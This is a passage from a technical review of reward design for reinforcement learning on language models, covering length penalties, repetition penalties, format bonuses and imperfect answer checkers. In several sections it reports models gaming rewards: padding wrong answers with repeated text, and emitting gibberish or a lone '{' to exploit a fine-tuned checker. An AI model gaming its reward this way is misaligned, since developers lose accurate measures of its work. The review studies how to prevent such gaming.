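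Penalising length alone can make other behaviour worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against one of the five reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. The pattern held across four runs per setting.

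Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from one flaw in the reward to another. Part of the effect may simply be that a short answer has less room for caveats or reasoning. Either way, a fall in average length doesn't prove that a penalty removed only verbosity. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training and found none that reported enough evidence to show it had succeeded.

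### Where longer reasoning stops helping

To measure how much length is useful, Nohara and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics, varied the loss and the strength of the length penalty, and compared accuracy with average response length. In many comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The DeepSeek-trained 1.5B model showed the same pattern on programming problems.

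Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, as the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized version. Another exception was AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, where accuracy kept rising up to the longest responses tested, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length therefore depends on the model and how hard the questions are, and a penalty tuned on easier problems could cut off reasoning that harder ones need. The penalties may have changed more than length, so the curves don't show what would happen if the same model wrote more.

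To find out why accuracy fell, Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each question and looked at the most common answer. It was right more often as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising. An example with ten responses to each of two questions shows how both can happen:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Right responses | Most common answer right |
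| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter reasoning | 9 right, 1 wrong | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 65% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer reasoning | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers | 5 right, 5 different wrong answers | 60% | 2 of 2 |

On the second question, longer reasoning makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake that many responses share, but it also gives each response more chances to make other errors. A user who takes a majority vote over many responses may therefore want longer reasoning than a user who reads only one.

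## Why responses repeat themselves

Some responses that reach the token limit would never have finished, because the model had started writing the same words over and over. "Repetition" can mean such a loop, but it can also mean that a model restates a finished answer, or that all its responses to a question come out alike. On the ticket question, the differences look like this:

| Problem | Example | What can encourage it |
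| --- | --- | --- |
| Loop | "6 × 7 = 42, so 6 × 7 = 42, so 6 × 7 = 42", up to the limit | A reward for length, or a weak penalty on long wrong responses |
| Restated answer | The model boxes 42, sums up its working and boxes 42 again | A reward for length, or an extractor that accepts several boxes |
| Convergence | All eight rollouts use the same method and nearly the same words | A reward for correctness alone |

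Repetition loops often start in the base model, as they did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning. A reward for correctness normally discourages them, because a response that never reaches an answer gets no reward. But if every rollout for a question fails, a looping response scores no worse than the others, so the behavior can persist. Dividing the loss by response length also reduces the penalty per token for long wrong responses, including those that loop.

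Restating a correct answer usually doesn't lower the reward, because a reward for correctness doesn't depend on what follows the answer, as long as the extractor can still find it. Verma's one-box rule would discourage a second box. Text after the answer can be useful, since a check such as "42 / 7 = 6" could catch a mistake, unlike a second summary.

Rechecking may also come from the base model. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a rule-based checker and counted words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively". Accuracy rose steadily, but these words did not become much more common. Response length fell at first and then recovered, without ever exceeding the base model's. During the recovery, the model's output moved closer to the base model's, so the KL penalty may have been restoring the base model's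 behaviour.

### Repeating text to collect a length reward

The clearest case of a reward causing loops comes from another experiment by Yeo and colleagues. They started with a Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned to imitate long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. With a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer, its responses grew until many hit the length limit, and training accuracy fell. To control the growth, the researchers designed a "cosine reward", which depends on length as well as correctness:

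reward = b + (a − b) × (1 + cos(π × n / L)) / 2

Here n is the response's length, L is the limit, a is the reward at length zero and b is the reward just below the limit. For right answers, a is 2 and b is 1. For wrong answers, a is −10 and b is 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. With the limit of 14,336 tokens used in these runs, the rewards are:

| Length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
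| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 |

The reward for longer wrong responses was meant to make the model think for longer when it was likely to be wrong. But when the model can't solve a question, it can still gain 7.1 points by lengthening a wrong response from 3,584 tokens to 10,752, whatever the extra tokens contain.

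The cosine reward stabilised length and accuracy, but with more training the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating text instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. Repetition was worse when training accuracy was low, as we would expect if the model was collecting the reward for long wrong answers.

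They then added a repetition penalty of 0.05 for each token in an exact repeat of a 40-token sequence. By the formula above, one more token adds at most 5π / 14,336 = 0.0011 to the reward of a wrong response, so the penalty for a copied token is about 45 times the largest increase it can bring through added length. The run with the penalty produced shorter responses and did better on the benchmarks than the run without it.

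The incentive, the behaviour and the effect of the remedy are consistent with one another, but the published curves show length, accuracy and the count of "alternatively," rather than the share of repeated text. That count is a poor measure of good reasoning. In another run, the researchers discounted the correctness reward by 1% for each token between a decision and the end of the response. The model then wrote "alternatively," more often because it gave up on approaches too quickly, and it scored 47.9% on MATH-500, down from 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

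*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploited rewards for length. The researchers also tried rewarding the number of reasoning actions in a solution, with a cap to limit similar exploitation.

### Little evidence against format rewards

*Reward Functions*, a page of Hugging Face's TRL manual, describes repetition as a common way of exploiting rewards for length or format. It cites the paper by Yeo and colleagues, whose reward had no format component, so the claim has much less support for format rewards.

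An ordinary format reward does little to encourage repetition, because one valid box earns the full reward and some designs require each tag to appear exactly once. In experiments by Xin and colleagues, training on format alone reduced repetition. Ben Chaliah and Dellagi's reward for early tags could encourage padding, but they don't report that this happened.

The closest examples are two runs by Egashira and colleagues in which OLMo ended up copying its prompt or repeating words, but neither run used a reward for layout.

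### Counting repeated sequences

Training libraries offer a simpler repetition penalty based on n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. Swift's *Reward Function*, a manual page for one such library, describes a version that splits the text into words and by default looks at sequences of three:

penalty = maximum penalty × (1 − distinct sequences / all sequences)

Suppose a response consists of "so x is 4" three times in a row. Its 12 words form 10 three-word sequences, but only 4 are distinct: "so x is", "x is 4", "is 4 so" and "4 so x". The repeated share is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, so with a maximum penalty of 1, the penalty is 0.6.

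TRL uses the same formula and defaults but counts tokens instead of words. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends combining this penalty with the cosine reward, and both libraries credit the method to Yeo and colleagues. But the libraries' version is quite different from the one in the experiment. If we count each word as one token, the experiment's penalty would not apply to "so x is 4" until the model had written it 11 times in a row, because no 40-token sequence recurs before then.

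In the experiment, the researchers also penalized the repeated tokens themselves, which they found worked better than a single penalty for the whole response. The libraries return one number per response, so under GRPO, correct steps before a loop get the same penalty as the loop.

### Padding that escapes and algebra that doesn't

The three-word count is easy to evade by rephrasing. "So x is 4, hence x equals 4, this means x must be 4" states the answer three times, but its 12 three-word sequences are all different, so the penalty is 0. A 40-token count misses this too. Penalising copied text also doesn't reliably control length. When Yeo and colleagues gave right answers a higher reward for being longer, response length rose sharply even with the repetition penalty in place.

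The same count punishes some useful text. Consider three lines of correct algebra:

a + b + c = 12

a + b + c − c = 12 − c

a + b = 12 − c

If each letter, number and symbol counts as a word, the lines contain 23 three-word sequences, of which 16 are distinct. The penalty is 0.30, half the loop's penalty. A truth table receives a larger penalty than the loop. With three variables and a result column, it has 8 rows of 4 entries, each "true" or "false". Written as plain words, the entries form 30 three-word sequences, but two words can form only 8 different ones, so the penalty is at least 0.73.

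When all the rollouts for a question are correct, GRPO magnifies even a small penalty, just as it magnifies a small format bonus. Training then discourages the response with the most careful algebra.

*HAPO* (2025), a method for making reasoning more concise, provides some evidence that penalising repetition can reduce accuracy. The researchers added a penalty equal to the share of a response's tokens that fall in repeated three-token sequences. Responses became shorter, but accuracy dropped by a further 5% or so on GSM8K, 8% on MATH-500 and 9% on AIME 2024. The researchers suspect the penalty was too strong and suggest using longer sequences and a smaller weight. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of shorter responses, so some of the loss may come from the shorter length.

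Detecting real loops takes a stricter test. *LZ Penalty* (2025) combined a search for strings that occur at least 20 times with a judgement from GPT-4o, which was told to ignore text that was merely repetitive. This test would probably not flag the algebra as a loop, but calling a second model on every rollout would make training more expensive.

### Two composite penalties

Some recipes combine several checks. *Time-R1* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3B model to work out when news events happened, and subtracts the larger of a length penalty and a repetition penalty from the reward. The length penalty rises from 0 at 900 tokens to 0.3 at the 1,024-token limit. The repetition penalty, which can reach 0.5, is the highest of three scores: one for more than five identical words in a row, one for recurring phrases and one for low n-gram diversity across the whole response.

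Taking the highest score avoids penalising the same loop three times. However, a response that already has the maximum repetition penalty is not penalised further for growing longer. The penalty is also large enough that, under the strict scoring rule, a perfect but highly repetitive answer scores about the same as a clean answer whose date is seven months off, which earns e^(−0.1 × 7) = 0.50.

*Structure Over Scale* penalizes repetition, empty reasoning and "hallucinated turns", in which the model continues the conversation by writing someone else's part. These penalties make sense because the researchers started from base models, which have not yet learned to stop after one reply. The total format penalty is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

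When computing advantages, only *Structure Over Scale* divides by the standard deviation, so a small penalty stays small in *Time-R1*. Neither paper tests its repetition penalty in isolation. *Time-R1* calls its penalty particularly effective and points to example responses, while the experiments in *Structure Over Scale* compare ways of updating a model's weights.

### When different responses converge

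An n-gram penalty is calculated separately for each response. If all 16 rollouts are identical but contain no internal repetition, each gets a penalty of 0. Some convergence is harmless. The ticket question, for example, hardly needs more than one method. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* argues that training can remove so many approaches that accuracy collapses.

The paper groups responses into strategies. Two responses share a strategy if making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates on other responses affect both similarly. In a test on correct MATH-500 responses, these groups largely matched the solution methods that a language model identified.

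The argument rests on two theorems. The first is that, as long as a model still solves some questions, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO will very probably concentrate nearly all of its responses to each question on one strategy. The second is that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. If training keeps removing strategies, their number eventually falls below this minimum and accuracy drops sharply. The second theorem assumes that different questions rarely share an answer, so it doesn't apply to GPQA, where every answer is one of four letters.

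To detect the concentration early, the researchers use the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI):

MEI = |v₁ + ... + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + ... + |v_G|²)

Each v is the direction in which reinforcing one response would push the model's output scores. The index is about 1 if the directions are unrelated and G if they are all the same. For 16 vectors of equal length, it is 1 plus 15 times their average similarity. The researchers set the alarm at 1.013, based on normal variation before training. That threshold is equivalent to an average similarity of only 0.0009. In their GRPO run, the index exceeded it early in training, before the index's final surge and the drop in accuracy. The alarm therefore gives a warning of the collapse but little indication of when it will happen.

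On AIME 2026, all five standard recipes eventually collapsed, including one with a KL penalty. The paper's remedy, Mesh Learning, suggests four solution methods for each training question and adds a loss term that holds back strategies growing faster than the others. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% with GRPO. GRPO with only the suggestions added still scored 43.3%, so the suggestions alone don't explain the improvement.

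The 13.4-point gain amounts to about four problems, but the results with many attempts are more convincing. With 128 attempts at each problem, Mesh Learning's lead on AIME 2026 was 32.6 points. A model that always takes the same approach should gain little from extra attempts, so a loss of strategies would explain this large lead. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the lead was only 6.9 points.

The loss term could have encouraged padding. It compares how probable the correct responses are under each strategy, and long responses are less probable because they contain more tokens. Dividing the log-probability by length would correct for this, but the model could then improve a strategy's score by adding predictable filler. The researchers avoided the problem by measuring how much each strategy's score had changed since training began.

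A sudden drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model has lost its strategies. In *Structure Over Scale*, a constant learning rate was enough to make every method collapse immediately, and gradually lowering the rate prevented this. The evidence for strategy collapse is also about how models solve problems rather than how they word their answers, so a model could keep several strategies while presenting them all in the same template.

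## Changing the reward: bonuses, checkers and error correction

A format bonus does the most harm on questions that the model always gets wrong, because GRPO then scales even a tiny bonus up to a full-strength training signal. The simplest remedy is to remove the bonus. Developers who need the format can keep the bonus smaller than the reward for a right answer, give it only for right answers, or normalize the two rewards separately before adding them.

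### One group of four rollouts

Suppose a model writes four rollouts for the ticket question and gets two of them correct. One correct rollout and one incorrect rollout follow the required layout. A tolerant extractor can read all four answers, while a strict one can read only the two in the required layout. A correct answer earns 1, and every row uses the tolerant extractor unless otherwise noted.

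| Reward | Right, formatted | Right, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Answer only, strict extractor | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Format bonus of 1 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Format bonus of 0.1 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for right answers only | +1.09 | +0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
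| Separate normalization, format weight 0.1 | +1.10 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.10 |

With a format bonus of 1, a correct answer in the wrong layout earns the same reward as an incorrect answer in the required layout. With any smaller bonus, the correct answer earns more, which is why *Structure Over Scale* keeps its format penalties below its reward for correctness.

The last three rows barely differ, but they diverge when the answers are all wrong or all right. In the next table, three of the four rollouts follow the layout. Each cell gives the advantage of those three, then that of the fourth.

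| Reward | All wrong | All right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Answer only, strict extractor | 0, 0 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| Format bonus of 0.1 | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for right answers only | 0, 0 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| Separate normalization, format weight 0.1 | +0.06, −0.17 | +0.06, −0.17 |

Giving the bonus only for right answers, as Verma recommends, helps only with questions the model can't solve. When every answer is right, the unformatted rollout still gets −1.73 even though its working is correct, as it would with a strict extractor and no bonus.

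Separate normalization is the only one of these designs in which a small weight stays small. It computes one advantage from the answer reward and another from the format reward, and only then applies the weight:

A = A_answer + w × A_format

If all the answers are wrong, A_answer is 0 and w still multiplies the remaining format signal. The method, GDPO, comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2026), who also normalize the result across the whole batch. That changes little if many questions in the batch have both right and wrong answers, but it would bring the format signal back to full strength if nearly every question were too hard.

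### Tests of separate normalization and conditional bonuses

GDPO addresses a different problem. Suppose one of two rollouts earns neither the format reward nor the answer reward. GRPO gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both. The paper also claims that GDPO provides a training signal when all rollouts have the same total reward, for example when two earn only the format reward and a third earns only the answer reward. This is wrong for two equally weighted rewards, because the two sets of advantages are opposites and cancel.

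In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

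For a 3B model, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The model in the third row never produced the full format but still reached 29.3% accuracy, so the benchmark evidently doesn't require that format, and GDPO's extra accuracy is probably not just better formatting. Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% format score to unstable training. Another possibility is that the format reward, whose range was a sixth of the correctness reward's, was too weak without the division by the standard deviation.

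They tested conditional bonuses on length instead of layout, training a 7B model with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. When every short response received the reward, accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO. When only correct short responses received it, accuracy was 53.3% with GRPO and 57.7% with GDPO. On the other four benchmarks, requiring a correct answer changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction.

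Cutting the weight of the unconditional reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many responses ran over the limit. At full weight, the model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and a lower weight presumably only delays learning something so easy. The same could happen with tags, even under GDPO, but I expect a layout bonus to do less damage than a length reward because tags don't leave less room for reasoning.

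### Many layouts in one run

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the format reward but varies the format. For each question, the training code picks one of 13 prompt templates at random, or one of 35 for one model. All eight rollouts for the question use the same template, so GRPO compares rollouts that share a prompt. Some templates ask for think and answer tags, some for a check of the work in separate tags, and some for free-form reasoning. Each template has its own format reward. For the free-form templates, this reward is always 1, so it has no effect.

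The idea is that training should push the model towards better mathematics by about the same amount under every template, while the pushes towards particular tags differ and partly cancel. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Many templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6% | 44.1% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-trained 1.5B | 52.8% | 54.4% | 58.2% |
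| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7% | 53.9% | 56.2% |

These scores are from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the benchmarks themselves. The comparison runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while training with many templates could continue past 2,000. Some of its lead may therefore come from having more checkpoints to choose from.

When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards but kept the templates, the model ignored the instructions, fell back on free-form reasoning and collapsed at around step 1,500. So format rewards can help accuracy if they keep a model from settling into a single style. But the method varies only the layout of the reasoning, and the checker always read the answer from a box, so it may do nothing about the fixation on boxes that Chang and colleagues found.

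### A second opinion on rejected answers

Changing how rewards are combined doesn't help if the checker misjudges the answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three rule-based checkers misjudge answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments. On responses from a 32B reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of the right answers.

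The rules also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated. So the comparison step's false negative rate may rise during training, even though the extractor's tends to fall.

Huang and colleagues kept the rules and added a 1.5B reasoning model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. The added model can remove false negatives, but any new errors it introduces are false positives. Suppose the rules have an FNR of 14% and an FPR of 0, so J is 0.86. If the second checker accepts half of the rejected right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, J rises only to 0.88, and there are now false positives that the model being trained could exploit.

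With the recheck, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second checker on labelled examples. Its recall on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%, but it worked less well as a reward. At around step 450 the training reward rose sharply, and the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6%.

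They also attacked the checkers directly with several kinds of wrong answers. The table includes a 3B checker from *xVerify* (2025), which outputs a verdict without reasoning first.

| Wrong answers accepted | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | xVerify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty symbols, such as "{" | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Prefixes that vouch for the answer | 21.7% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
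| Did the model exploit it in training? | No | Yes | No |

Fine-tuning the checker halved the success rate of gibberish in attack tests, yet the model used gibberish against the fine-tuned checker and not against the original. Attack tests evidently can't predict which faults a model will find. Lyu and colleagues showed that this also depends on what the model happens to write. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger model would have exploited the original checker too. The results for xVerify are more reassuring, because attacks on it almost never succeeded. When xVerify supplied the reward, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

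Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct defence, fine-tuning a judge on tokens known to make it accept wrong answers. Over ten runs, this cut average false positives in training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen without it. A new search still found tokens that made the fine-tuned judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

### How much accuracy a better checker buys

xVerify gets about 97% of verdicts right on its own test set, where Math-Verify gets 65.9%. But Gupta and Joshi found that xVerify beat Math-Verify by only 0.8 points as a training reward. The test set favours xVerify because half its questions are of kinds that Math-Verify was not built for. Math-Verify got 29.7% of verdicts right on classification questions and 53.8% on multiple choice, but 86.7% on mathematics, where it trailed xVerify by only 8 to 10 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026)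 likewise found that a strong model checker matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on questions of that kind. Their audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. All of those responses contained a box, so missing boxes can't explain the rejections. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. Two language models had to agree before an answer counted as wrongly rejected, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one error.

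These rejections can leave a question with no training signal. Early in training, the rules marked all eight rollouts wrong for 50% of the questions, while language models did so for only 35%.

TinyV is a 1.5B model that rechecks rejected answers and outputs only "True" or "False". It adds about 6% to the cost of training. Xu and colleagues trained two models with and without it on 5,000 questions chosen because they had produced false negatives.

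| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | With TinyV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Average of the other three | 49.5% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Average of all four | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The headline gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions with hard-to-verify answers. Language models scored that benchmark, and TinyV was trained on language models' verdicts, so shared mistakes could have inflated the gain. A rule-based checker scored the other three benchmarks and may have missed some right answers in forms that TinyV had accepted. TinyV probably helps on answers that rule-based checkers handle badly, but the results show little sign that it makes Qwen2.5-7B better at mathematics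 in general.

### Subtracting the errors on average

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, a formula can correct the rewards without a better checker. For random errors, the average emitted reward is FPR + J × r*. Solving for r* gives the backward estimate:

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

For a checker with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 10%, an accepted response scores 0.98 / 0.88 = 1.114 and a rejected one scores −0.02 / 0.88 = −0.023. A correct response then averages 0.9 × 1.114 − 0.1 × 0.023 = 1, and an incorrect one averages 0.02 × 1.114 − 0.98 × 0.023 = 0, which are the intended rewards. The correction also adds noise, because the two scores lie 1/J apart. With a J of 0.1, a single checker mistake changes a reward by 10.

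The formula has no effect when used on its own before GRPO's normalization. It subtracts one constant from the reward and divides by another, and *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that this leaves every advantage unchanged. Researchers therefore apply their corrections after normalization. Even then, if all questions share the same error rates, dividing by J only scales up every update by the same factor, which Adam mostly cancels.

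The factor does matter if training includes a KL penalty, because the final accuracy then depends on J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive a formula for it:

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀) / p₀) × exp(−J / (β × σ)))

Here p is the final accuracy on a question, p₀ is the starting accuracy, β is the strength of the KL penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the emitted rewards, which depends on p. With a p₀ of 20% and a β of 1, the model settles at 68% if the rewards are clean and at 41% if the FPR and FNR are both 25%. Dividing the advantages by J, which is 0.5 in the noisy case, would raise the 41% to 65%. But a β of 1 is a very strong penalty. With a weak one, the model ends near 100% with or without the correction, and many recent recipes have no KL penalty.

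El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, and they report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Part of the benefit may depend on their set-up, which left out clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping raised the accuracy of an uncorrected noisy run by about 6 points.

### A correction that needs one error rate

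Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose both a backward and a forward correction. The forward one reweights each response's contribution so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards, and it needs only the FNR. A simple pair of weights shows how the FPR can drop out:

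accepted response: FNR

rejected response: FNR − 1

With an FNR of 10%, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A right response averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong one averages −J, which is −0.88 for the same checker. Probability therefore shifts from wrong responses to right ones. A higher FPR would weaken this shift but not reverse it, as long as J stays above 0. The weights also never exceed 1 in magnitude. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

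During training, a small model rechecks about 10% of the rejected responses to estimate the false negative rate (FNR). Its judgements change only this estimate and never reward a particular response, so the trained model would gain less reward from exploiting its errors than from exploiting TinyV's.

The results Gupta and Joshi cite depend heavily on where the errors came from. With artificial rejections that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, about as much as a second opinion from a small model did.

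Both methods assume random errors, and a missing box breaks this assumption. If an extractor rejects every unboxed answer, the backward formula still gives a correct boxed rollout 1.114 and a correct unboxed one −0.023. The correction makes up for the rejections on average, but it can't distinguish correct rejected answers from wrong ones, so the incentive to use a box remains.

A wrong answer key is worse because it can make J negative for a question, as it does when the key lists 13 for the ticket question. A correction based on a positive J for the whole dataset can't reverse that sign. This is probably why the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that a model can learn to trigger.

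### Rewards that skip extraction

VeriFree and RLPR, two methods that Gupta and Joshi review, don't use a checker. The model writes its reasoning as usual, then the training code puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go and measures the probability the model assigns to it. This avoids having to extract a boxed answer or use a judge that the model could exploit. The model can't copy the reference because it doesn't see it while reasoning.

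VeriFree uses the probability of the whole reference answer as the reward. If the model has worked out that 6 × 7 = 42 and would write "42" next with a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.9. An exact-match checker would give 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the two rewards are equal on average when there is only one correct way to write the answer. When there are several, VeriFree has the same problem with false negatives as exact matching. A model that would write "42 dollars" 60% of the time and "42" only 30% of the time gets a reward of 0.3, even if its working is perfect. Gupta and Joshi see VeriFree as replacing a model checker's false positives with the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

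RLPR averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, whereas VeriFree multiplies them. If the model gives three reference tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, VeriFree's reward is 0.08 and RLPR's is 0.63. Averaging reduces the penalty for one unexpected word, but also for one decisive mistake. If the reference is −50 and the model gives the digits probabilities near 1 but the minus sign only 0.05, RLPR's reward is still about 0.68.

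On general questions, RLPR's score ranked a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model checker. It still scores correct paraphrases too low. Such methods are hard to compare across papers because evaluating the trained models still requires a checker, and different checkers have given the same method different scores.

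## Changing the system: separating reasoning from formatting

Even with better rewards and checkers, one model still has to solve the problem and format the answer in the same response. Developers can instead give the formatting to a separate component. If that component puts 42 in the box, the reasoning model can end with "so the total is 42 dollars" without losing reward. Developers then don't need a format bonus, which can dominate the training signal on hard questions. The same idea works for reward models and for weights, where developers try to confine an unwanted habit to one part and then delete it.

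Researchers tested two of these designs only at generation time, on models that were already trained, so the results can't show how the designs would affect training. Other researchers tested their designs during reinforcement learning, but mostly to address problems other than answer layout.

### At generation time: answer first, format second

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to reason and format in one response. The tax is a model's score when it answers freely minus its score when it has to use JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They compared five strategies:

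| Strategy | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Freeform | Answers with no format request |
| One turn | Reasons and answers in the required format |
| One turn with thinking | Reasons in a hidden scratchpad, then writes the formatted response |
| Two turns | Answers freely, then reformats that answer in a second call |
| Two turns with thinking | The same, with a hidden scratchpad before the free answer |

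Some of the formatted runs also used constrained decoding. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the format's grammar.

When asked for a specific format without constrained decoding or thinking, the six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average across MATH-500, GPQA and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. With the grammar and examples in the prompt, the format request caused most of the drop in accuracy, lowering it by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was 55.7% with it and 57.3% without it, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers.

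Formatted responses were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 nano had to write XML under constrained decoding and filled the answer field with "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its score on MATH-500 fell by 59 points.

Using two turns recovered most of the lost accuracy. The table shows the change from freeform accuracy in points, averaged over the four formats, with thinking turned off.

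| Model | GPQA, one turn | GPQA, two turns | MATH-500, one turn | MATH-500, two turns | ZebraLogic, one turn | ZebraLogic, two turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
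| Nemotron-3-Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

The positive numbers under "two turns" are odd, because faithfully reformatting an answer can't make it more accurate. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 8 points higher on GPQA after reformatting than with its free answers. Either the second call did some of the reasoning, or the scoring program had missed answers in the free text that it could find once they were in a fixed place. If it had missed answers, part of the recovery would come from the format making them easier to extract. Lee and colleagues had the same problem on MATH-500, where their extraction rules missed correct answers inside certain markup and made the tax look larger than it was. They switched to a model judge for that benchmark but kept text patterns for the two multiple-choice ones.

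Thinking before a one-turn response also recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it made results significantly worse in 11 of 72 comparisons, while using two turns did so in only 2. Using two turns also helped on writing tasks, where thinking didn't. Asking for LaTeX lowered Qwen3-32B's writing score by 6.8 points in one turn and by 0.5 points in two.

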